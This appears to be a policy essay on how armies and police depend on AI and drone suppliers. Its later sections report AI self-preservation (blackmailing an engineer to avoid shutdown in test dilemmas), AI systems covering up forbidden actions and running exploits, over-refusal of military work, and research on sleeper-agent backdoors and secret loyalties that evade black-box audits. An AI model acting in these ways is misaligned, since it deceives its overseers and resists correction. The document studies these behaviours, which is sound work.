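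Interfaces, the rules by which parts of a system exchange data, can be as restrictive as contracts. If a drone accepts commands only in its maker's private format, an army that wants different command software needs the maker's help or different drones. Cheap Ukrainian navigation modules can work with many airframes partly because the flight controllers in small drones often use formats that hobbyists published years ago.

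A buyer can also come to depend on the supplier's engineers. For example, an engineer working alongside intelligence officers might learn that they want enemy vehicles grouped by battalion, and change the software that week. After a year of such changes, the engineer knows why the software works as it does, and perhaps nobody in uniform does. A rival with a better product could still need months to learn what the officers need.

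In September 2026 The Intercept published more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents, which it had sued to obtain. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes for uses ranging from "warfighting" to logistics, and some of this work became the basis for AI tools on classified networks. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that the terms have "engineers working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance and targeting systems.

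The documents are good evidence of close collaboration on general-purpose models, but weaker evidence of dependence. Many are heavily redacted, and a buyer that works closely with a supplier's engineers can avoid depending on them if its own programmers also learn the system. An army can require this training and written documentation in the contract, though a department in a hurry may skip both.

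Secrecy also makes it harder to judge whether changing suppliers would be worthwhile. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) doubt that the Pentagon can always get the data it needs to monitor its suppliers' proprietary systems. An army that can't measure how often its current software mistakes a tractor for a tank has no good way to tell whether a rival's software makes fewer mistakes. Toh and Ayoub also found that the Pentagon increasingly directs its AI spending to a handful of firms, so there may be fewer rivals to compare.

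### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 is a rare public test of how long a military takes to change AI suppliers. Claude is a general-purpose model that was used for planning and intelligence work, so its removal is weak evidence of how long it would take to replace software inside drones.

Officials knew from the start that they could not switch Claude off immediately. Two weeks before the break with Anthropic, one of them told Axios that there would have to be "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). President Trump then allowed a six-month phase-out (WBHM, *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*). On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products being used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg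 Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Palantir's Maven Smart System had changed over months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Trump's six-month deadline had passed on 27 August. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September. Most of the work had already moved by then, so a ruling for Anthropic would not have brought it back.

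The Pentagon probably finished replacing Claude in the autumn, but the evidence is thin. In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the system in which the Pentagon made much of the change, so Sankar had an incentive to say it went smoothly. The Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed that the last tenth moved.

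The department also does not appear to have published what the change cost. The cost would include the new models, security approvals for running them on classified networks, and staff time spent checking that prompts and procedures written for Claude still worked. The department would have spent some of that money anyway, because it wanted more suppliers.

Michael told reporters that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He was defending his own decision, and he may have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude. Another official, who paid for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes' work there would take four hours on government systems. This comparison is also a poor measure of what the Pentagon lost, because it was with GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, which did not let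 staff build AI agents or connect the models to their email. A better model would have helped little without those connections.

Several things made Claude fairly easy to replace. OpenAI, Google and xAI already had Pentagon agreements. Soldiers used Claude partly through Palantir's software, so Palantir could change the model without changing the screens they worked with. General-purpose models also take instructions in ordinary language, so a prompt written for one often works on another with some adjustment. Claude also kept running throughout, because Anthropic could not access the Pentagon's copies and had offered to help with the transition.

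A supplier that cut off its model without warning would have caused far more trouble. Stanley estimates that units fighting in Iran would have gone more than a month without Claude before they began moving to a replacement. That is a long time in an air campaign, though they could have kept fighting with more staff and slower planning.

Michael sensibly concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the quarrel, since that model might also have fallen behind its rivals. The department has applied this lesson to its unclassified work too. It added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

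Small contractors moved faster than the Pentagon. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped relying on Claude for defence work and were replacing it. Their engineers could probably choose another model without waiting for security approvals on dozens of classified networks.

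In an earlier case, the Pentagon had to replace Google, which wrote software for Project Maven that identified vehicles and people in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop. Google finished the contract anyway, then declined to seek another. According to Business Law Today, leaving early would have hurt Google's record of past performance, which officials consult when they award new contracts. Because Google stayed until the contract ended, the Pentagon had time to find other companies, and Maven grew much larger without Google.

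Changing suppliers is slower when no supplier has a working product. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets, did not get an effective prototype, and eventually reassigned the work to Anduril. Development began in 2018 and was still under way in 2026.

### Drone wingmen

The US Air Force has tried to make its drone wingmen easier to separate from their suppliers. It forecasts spending $8.9 billion on the programme, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, from 2025 to 2029. In June 2026 it chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first aircraft, while six other companies compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*).

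The US government owns the interface between the mission software and the aircraft, which the Air Force calls the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. The mission software might direct the aircraft to fly ahead of a crewed fighter and search an area with radar. The aircraft maker's flight software then works out how to turn and climb without stalling. Because the two communicate by published rules, a software company can write for an aircraft it did not build. In tests that the Air Force announced in February 2026, software from RTX's Collins Aerospace flew General Atomics' prototype and software from Shield AI flew Anduril's.

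If a software supplier refused to let its product attack ships, the Air Force could load a competitor's software onto the same aircraft, an option F-35 customers don't have. It could then test the new software in simulators, fly it beside crewed fighters and teach pilots how it behaves. This might take many months, because a jet that carries missiles needs careful testing whoever writes the code, but the Air Force would not have to redesign or replace the aircraft.

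Owning the interface does not give the Air Force the source code on either side of it. It may still need the original company to fix a fault inside the mission software, and the aircraft makers can still influence the force through flight software, repairs and spare parts. The Air Force also needs another supplier to switch to. If one of the six companies wins all the production work and the other five disband their teams, the Air Force will own an interface that no rival is ready to use. It could avoid this by paying at least one runner-up to keep its software current, though the spending would look wasteful in years without a dispute.

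The wingman programme is better evidence about drone forces than the replacement of Claude, but it shows only how the system is designed to work, because the Air Force has not yet had to replace a software supplier in a dispute. The programme also covers only one kind of drone. A small attack drone that an army buys with guidance software already installed may have no comparable interface unless the army asked for one.

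### Models that a buyer can run alone

Developers of open-weight models publish the model weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models. An army that downloads such a model doesn't need an account with the developer, and the developer can't see how the army uses the model or switch it off. If the licence allows, the army can also retrain the model, which largely settles the question that the Pentagon's guide leaves open.

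Developers of open-weight models can set a usage policy but have little hope of enforcing it. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had nonetheless built a military intelligence tool from an older version of Llama. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. That month, Meta gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

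Open software is already common on drones. ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that volunteers maintain, can fly an aircraft along a planned route. Its developers have pledged not to knowingly help anyone build it into a weapon. Ukraine's security service used it anyway in June 2025, when it launched drones from trucks deep inside Russia and attacked bombers at their airfields. Joseph Redmon, a computer scientist who created a widely used open program for recognising objects in images, stopped his research in 2020 because of its military uses and the threat to privacy. Other programmers kept developing the program.

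Open-weight models make an army less dependent on its supplier, but the best ones tend to be some months behind the best closed models. Many of the strongest also come from Chinese companies, which American officials are unlikely to trust with military plans. Even with the weights, an army can't find out everything a model might do, so its inspectors could miss a hidden backdoor. The army also needs its own chips and engineers, and the developer may decide not to publish the next version.

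These drawbacks matter less for jobs in which an older model stays useful. For those, a smaller state might well prefer a model it can keep to a better one that a foreign company could withdraw. On a drone, the army's own footage of enemy vehicles probably matters more than having the newest general-purpose model, so open software may already be good enough.

Open-weight models are a problem for people who want developers to keep some limits on military use. The features that protect an elected government from a supplier's arbitrary decisions would also let a would-be dictator ignore that supplier's refusal.

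### Six suppliers and one satellite network

The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones after its second Gauntlet. If one company supplied the autonomy software for an army with that many drones and then withdrew, all 60,000 would lose support. If six companies each supplied the software for 10,000 drones and one withdrew, only 10,000 would lose support. Those drones could still fly with the software already on board, but they would get no updates.

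Suppose each company has a 5 percent chance of withdrawing in any year and decides independently of the others. Under either arrangement, the army loses support for 3,000 drones a year on average (5 percent of 60,000), but the losses are spread differently.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one supplier withdraws in a year | Chance that the whole force is affected |
|---|---|---|
| One software supplier | 5% | 5% |
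| Six software suppliers | About 26% | 1 in 64 million |
| Six software suppliers and one shared satellite network | About 30% | About 5% |

With six suppliers, one withdraws support roughly every four years, but the army almost never loses support for all its drones at once. Most armies should accept that trade. An army that loses updates for 10,000 drones can send the others to the most heavily jammed part of the front, while one that loses updates for all 60,000 may lose the campaign.

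The last row shows the case where every drone needs the same satellite network, whose owner also has a 5 percent chance of withdrawing. If the owner withdraws, all 60,000 drones lose their connection, whoever wrote their software. The army has paid for six software suppliers but is almost as likely to lose the use of its whole force as it was with one. The loss would also be immediate, as it was for Ukraine in October 2026, whereas drones that miss updates get worse over weeks.

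A second satellite network, radio relays, or enough on-board autonomy to finish a mission without any link would help. But the suppliers must also be independent of each other. If all six software companies are American, a single US export decision could cut an allied army off from all of them.

The army also has to be able to move the 10,000 drones to another supplier. If a technician needs 15 minutes to load and check new software on each drone, 50 technicians working ten hours a day can finish the job in five days. This is possible only if the drones accept a competitor's software. If they don't, the army will have to open each one and replace a circuit board, or buy 10,000 new drones.

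### Police drones and their suppliers

American police depend on suppliers differently, because much of the software they use runs on the companies' servers. In a drone-as-first-responder programme, a drone waits in a dock, often on a roof, until someone calls the emergency number and an operator sends it to the address. It flies most of the way by itself, and the operator often sees video of the scene before a patrol car arrives. Police in Chula Vista, California, began the first such programme in 2018. Many more departments have started one since the Federal Aviation Administration sped up its approvals in 2025.

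A few companies dominate this market. Skydio and BRINC make drones in the United States. Flock Safety, best known for cameras that read licence plates, entered the business in 2024 by buying the start-up Aerodome. Axon, which makes Tasers and most of the body cameras that large American police departments use, works with Skydio and sells software for managing drones and their footage.

Police departments generally own their footage under their contracts, but a company often stores it. Skydio's drones can send video directly to Axon Evidence, the online archive where many departments already keep their body-camera recordings. A detective can then find all the video of a shooting in one place, but the department will find it harder to leave Axon. It can download its files, but it must keep some of them for decades, preserve their links to court cases, and be able to show a judge that nobody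 altered them during the move.

If a drone flies through its maker's online service, the maker also has the powers of a cloud supplier, including the power to suspend the account. Police could normally send officers instead, so a suspension would be much less dangerous than a cut-off during a battle. The danger would grow if a city relied on drones and hired fewer officers.

The clearest case of American police changing drone suppliers began with a government ban. Police used to buy most of their drones from DJI, a Chinese company whose products were cheap and reliable. Federal officials feared that Beijing could obtain data from the drones or interfere with them. Congress barred federal agencies from buying Chinese drones and later stopped state and local police from using federal money for them. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission blocked new foreign-made models from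 the American market, though police could keep using DJI models that the commission had already approved.

Florida made its police stop flying DJI drones in April 2023. The legislature had passed the law in 2021, so departments had some warning, but many still had to ground working aircraft before they could afford replacements. Police officers told state senators that the approved drones cost more and failed more often. The state later set aside $25 million to help pay for new ones. Florida's police did change suppliers, at considerable expense, but they did so because the state required it, not because DJI withdrew anything.

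### The Taser drone

Sometimes the supplier decides whether police can have a particular weapon. In June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans for a Taser-armed drone that could be stationed in schools. Axon's ethics board of outside experts had spent about a year considering a much smaller trial of such drones with a few police departments, and had voted eight to four against it. Smith announced the school version without giving the board a proper chance to review it.

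Nine of the board's twelve members resigned within days, and Smith paused the project. The board had no power to stop him, so the resignations worked mainly through publicity. They also removed most of the people within the company's process who had been willing to object. Smith has since said he still sees a future for drones with Tasers.

The episode gives some support to people who want suppliers to set limits, because public criticism persuaded a company not to build a weapon that some police departments might have bought. But the company had proposed the weapon itself, and a competitor could still make one. BRINC once promoted a drone with a stun gun for use against migrants at the Mexican border. Its founder later disowned the idea and promised not to build weapons. A state legislature that objects to armed police drones would be wiser to ban them than to rely on such promises.

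### A police department's bargaining power

A typical police department has far less influence over its suppliers than the Pentagon has. The United States has around 18,000 law enforcement agencies, most of them small. Suppose one with 200 officers pays Axon $600,000 a year for cameras, storage and drone software. Axon's revenue in 2024 was about $2.1 billion, so losing that customer would cost it less than 0.03 percent of its sales. A police chief who is unhappy with the company can complain or wait for the contract to end. The Pentagon can order a company to fill its orders first, exclude it from military work across the country, or pay six firms to compete behind an interface that the government owns.

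Baltimore and two smaller municipalities sued Axon in 2023, alleging that it had used a monopoly in body cameras to overcharge them. They would have had less reason to sue if they could easily have changed suppliers, though Axon disputes their claims.

Even ending a contract can be hard. Evanston, Illinois, cancelled its agreement with Flock in August 2025 because of concerns about who could search its licence-plate data. Flock took down most of its cameras there, then put them back up without the city's permission. Evanston sent Flock a legal demand and covered the cameras until the company removed them. This dispute was over fixed cameras, but a similar one could arise over a drone dock that a company owns and operates on the roof of a city building.

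Police have some advantages. A city council can vote to cancel a contract, and it answers to residents who may have seen the drones themselves. Departments can buy together through state purchasing agreements, which gives them more bargaining power, and a state can write rules that bind every supplier at once. Florida's ban on DJI shows how much a state can do, even though its police disliked the result.

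The fear about police drones is more about who else can see the footage than about a sudden shut-off. In August 2025 Flock acknowledged that it had run pilot projects with federal immigration and customs agencies and had explained them poorly to its local customers. Some police departments had not realised that federal agents could search their licence-plate data. If Flock or a competitor stored drone video in a similar system, federal agents might use a city's footage for deportations without the city's knowledge, even if the city had promised its residents not to help.

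## Whether trained behaviour can defeat an order

A police force that stores its own drone footage, or an army that runs its own copy of an AI model, still depends on how the developer trained the software before delivery to respond to orders. If the developer trained it to refuse some orders, the buyer may not find out until a commander gives one.

A large AI model computes its answers from billions of numbers called weights. During training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers or scores the answers it produces, and a program adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Every copy uses the weights that training produced, even on a sealed military network, so the developer can shape what a copy does without ever having access to it again. To remove an unwanted tendency, the buyer's engineers would usually have to retrain the model rather than delete a line of code,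 and retraining takes skill, computing power and often the developer's permission.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse particular tasks and to follow a written constitution. The D.C. Circuit quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that the constitution's principles include "respecting values such as individual privacy and political freedom".

Judge Lin found that Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was purely contractual, but even if nobody trained Claude on the ban itself, a general respect for privacy could affect how it responds. An analyst who asked it to list the friends of everyone at a protest march might get a refusal that no one at Anthropic had planned. It is unclear how likely this is with Claude Gov, the version the Pentagon used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded only that Claude Gov has some of the commercial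 model's protections.

Lawfare, a national security law website, had some sympathy with Hegseth on this point, though not with his methods. It considered parts of the constitution, such as the prohibitions on harming others, clearly impractical for military use.

### Refusal, error and hidden loyalty

Suppose an officer asks a general-purpose model to plan drone strikes on six enemy radars. The model could openly refuse. It could make a plain error, such as mistaking a weather station for one of the radars. Or it could have a hidden loyalty and produce a convincing plan that leaves one radar working to help someone else.

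An officer notices at once when a model refuses to plan strikes, and can plan them by hand or try another model, so a refusal usually causes only a delay. A bad plan is more dangerous and harder to interpret, because the same plan can result from an error or a hidden loyalty. Investigators might have to compare many plans to tell which. If 45 out of 50 mistakes helped the same party, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but lopsided training data might still have caused the pattern without anyone intending it.

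An error can also make a model do more than its user ordered. During the contract talks, Anthropic warned the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

A drone's guidance module is much simpler. Its target-recognition software takes in a camera image and calculates how closely each part resembles, say, a tank. It receives no information about who ordered the attack or whether a court has forbidden it, so it can't object to an order or favour a particular general. But its training determines what it treats as a target. If the maker trained it to ignore ambulances, the drone won't lock on to one, whoever is in command, and to the pilot this would seem like an unexplained refusal.

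| Behaviour | In a guidance module | In a general-purpose model | How the operator would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Only as a fixed limit, such as ignoring ambulances | Yes, depending on the wording and apparent purpose of a request | At once |
| Plain error | Yes, especially when a target looks unfamiliar | Yes | By checking the result |
| Hidden loyalty | No, though a programmer could hide a backdoor | Yes | Perhaps never |

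The best evidence on refusals and hidden loyalties comes from general-purpose models. In a drone force, it therefore applies mainly to the software that plans missions and assigns targets, and applies little to the drones themselves.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

A consumer AI model refuses much of the work soldiers do. The public version of ChatGPT, for instance, declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The article describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for more compliant models.

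The document, labelled P00003, expands the prototype agreement that OpenAI signed in 2025. It lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day.

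OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase was in the final contract. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesman, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department. "We rejected that language," he said, and the department agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The government changed its account of the document. The Intercept had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for final documents only, and the Pentagon released this one without marking it as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then told the reporters a few hours later to disregard that. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date.

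The denials may well be true, since agencies do release the wrong file and OpenAI's denial is specific. Either party could have settled the matter by publishing the signed text, but neither did. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, though this doesn't affect the document's contents.

Although the draft was rejected, it shows that the Pentagon wanted to influence how its models were trained as well as the terms for using them. It doesn't show how often the delivered models refuse, because OpenAI could have struck out the phrase and still supplied a model that almost never refuses. The draft also doesn't define "minimal". If military staff sent a model 10,000 requests a day, a refusal rate of 1 percent would mean 100 refusals, and a rate of 0.01 percent would mean one.

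The agreement OpenAI signed on 27 February, which allowed the Pentagon to use its models on classified networks, has a section with the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models. The Pentagon has blacked out all the text under that heading, which is the most important passage. The released papers also don't explain what the "national security problem sets" are.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". That reading goes further than the document, because a developer could remove refusals for military planning and still train a model not to help make a biological weapon. But Khlaaf is also uneasy about letting companies choose the safeguards, since the laws of war put these duties on states.

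A military has good reason to want models that refuse less often. A model that won't discuss air strikes is useless to an air force, and one that refuses unpredictably is worse, because staff can't plan around it. But the same training could also remove a refusal that might have stopped an illegal order, and the phrase "minimal refusal rates" covers both kinds of refusal.

### How reliably developers can shape behaviour

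Developers can change how a model responds to requests like those in its training, but they are much less sure of changing what it does in situations the training didn't cover.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried to correct a fault in older Claude models. In fictional dilemmas, these models sometimes did things their developer never wanted, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI assistant behaved well, which reduced bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained why the assistant acted as it did, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1 percent.

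Training on dilemmas that resembled the test didn't reduce bad behaviour in separate, broader audits. Training the model to give users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked better. The model improved as much on the original test with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and it did better on a broader audit.

A developer that wanted a model to refuse unlawful orders could train it on thousands of invented orders to fire on civilians, get an almost perfect test score, and still not know how the model would respond to an order to jam an opposition party's phones on election night. Teaching the principle behind the refusals would probably help, but the developer would have no realistic way to check whether it had.

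The way an army deploys a model could also weaken its training. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Contractors often give products their own names, so a model inside command software might run under a name its developer never used in training. The researchers also concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and hadn't prepared it to use software tools, as an army would want an AI agent to do. Anthropic has since changed that training, and its newer models behave much better on these tests.

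Even so, Anthropic's researchers were still dissatisfied at the end of 2026 with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

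OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports similar trouble with training a model on documents about AI systems that behave well or badly, before the later stages that teach it to reason. Documents about bad behaviour made the model worse in closely related situations, but the later training tended to remove the effect. In more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of documents about good behaviour lasted through later training. The two companies used different models and documents, and OpenAI called its results early, so the findings may conflict less than they appear to. Still, the difference suggests that a method that works for one developer may fail for another.

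Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the most encouraging results, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

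But public tests already existed for these faults, so the agents could measure whether each attempt had worked. An army can measure routine obedience in the same way, by collecting its staff's daily requests and counting how many the model refuses. Real orders to help with a coup are too rare to test a model this way. Unreliable training is therefore a bigger problem for people who hope a model will refuse such an order than for a government that wants help with ordinary planning.

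Anyone who plans to seize power with AI would also struggle to know whether a model's training would keep it loyal. A general would be relying on that training in a situation the model had never faced, and he couldn't rehearse it realistically without risking discovery.

### How well auditors can find a hidden loyalty

Testing works well for detecting ordinary refusals. If a model refuses one in every 1,000 legitimate requests, a test with 300 requests has about a 26 percent chance of revealing it, and a test with 3,000 has about a 95 percent chance. This calculation doesn't apply to a hidden loyalty that affects only certain situations, because a tester who doesn't know which situations those are may never include one.

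Further training may not remove such behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted concealed behaviour in test models and found that it could survive the standard safety training of the time.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, then tested whether people could find a model's concealed aim. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the hidden aim, partly by examining the model's internal workings and its training data. The fourth team, which had access to neither and could only send the model requests as an ordinary customer would, did not find it.

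A loyalty to a person may be harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave three sizes of Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, a secret loyalty to a particular politician. The models encouraged some users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would benefit the politician, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. The researchers then tried to detect the loyalty from the models' answers alone, as Marks's fourth team had done.

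The tests used five questioning techniques and varied how much the auditor knew. When the auditor didn't know which politician the models favoured, no technique revealed the loyalty in any of the three models, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation would bring it out. There were no successes in 450 answers at each of these levels of knowledge. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful technique worked 17 percent of the time on one model and less often on the others.

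An automated auditing program did little better. Without the politician's name, it couldn't reliably tell the altered models from normal ones. With all the details, it brought out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with the altered models. But the smallest unaltered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations, so an army that relied on such an audit might reject a harmless model.

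Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor that read samples of the data could pick out suspicious examples even when they were a small share of the total, though it became less precise as that share fell. A buyer might learn more from the training data than from months of questioning the finished model. But the buyer would need a contractual right to see the data, and a dishonest supplier could leave out the incriminating part.

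Lamerton and Roger used small models and didn't test methods that examine a model's internals, so their results don't show that hidden loyalties are undetectable. The results are still a warning about the Pentagon's tests of new Claude versions, because judging a model by its answers to realistic prompts resembles the methods that failed to find the hidden loyalty.

The loyalty was also unreliable. The models showed it only about 70 percent of the time in conversations designed to bring it out, which is probably not often enough for a plotter to depend on it.

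Looking inside models may become more important as their written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an older model's. An army with its own copy of the weights and the right specialists could examine the calculations that produce an answer, but one that rents a model through the cloud would normally have to trust the developer to do this.

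### The "black box" argument

Two appeals judges treated this uncertainty as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing on 19 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told them Anthropic could have built restrictions into the software "that the government isn't aware of".

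This is a fair description of the technology. But it applies equally to ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, as the government conceded in the California case, and the Pentagon was adopting those models while it removed Claude. If opacity alone justified excluding a supplier, the Pentagon would have to exclude the suppliers of those models too.

The government's better argument combines opacity with distrust of Anthropic, which had openly said which uses it opposed. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to prevent work the department considered authorised and necessary. That fear isn't absurd, since Anthropic could train the next version to refuse more requests.

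However, a company that announces its objections has told the buyer what to test for. If the Pentagon feared that a new Claude model would refuse to help with autonomous weapons, it could ask for such help before accepting the model. A supplier that planned to plant a hidden loyalty would have good reason to accept "all lawful uses" and avoid a public argument. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by Anthropic.

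The black-box problem is a good reason to examine every supplier's models closely, but it doesn't show that a supplier that never objects is safer. An army that uses command software to assign targets to drones could have a second developer's model check each plan and an officer approve it. The check would be weaker if both models had learned from the same data, and the officer would need enough time to read the plan.
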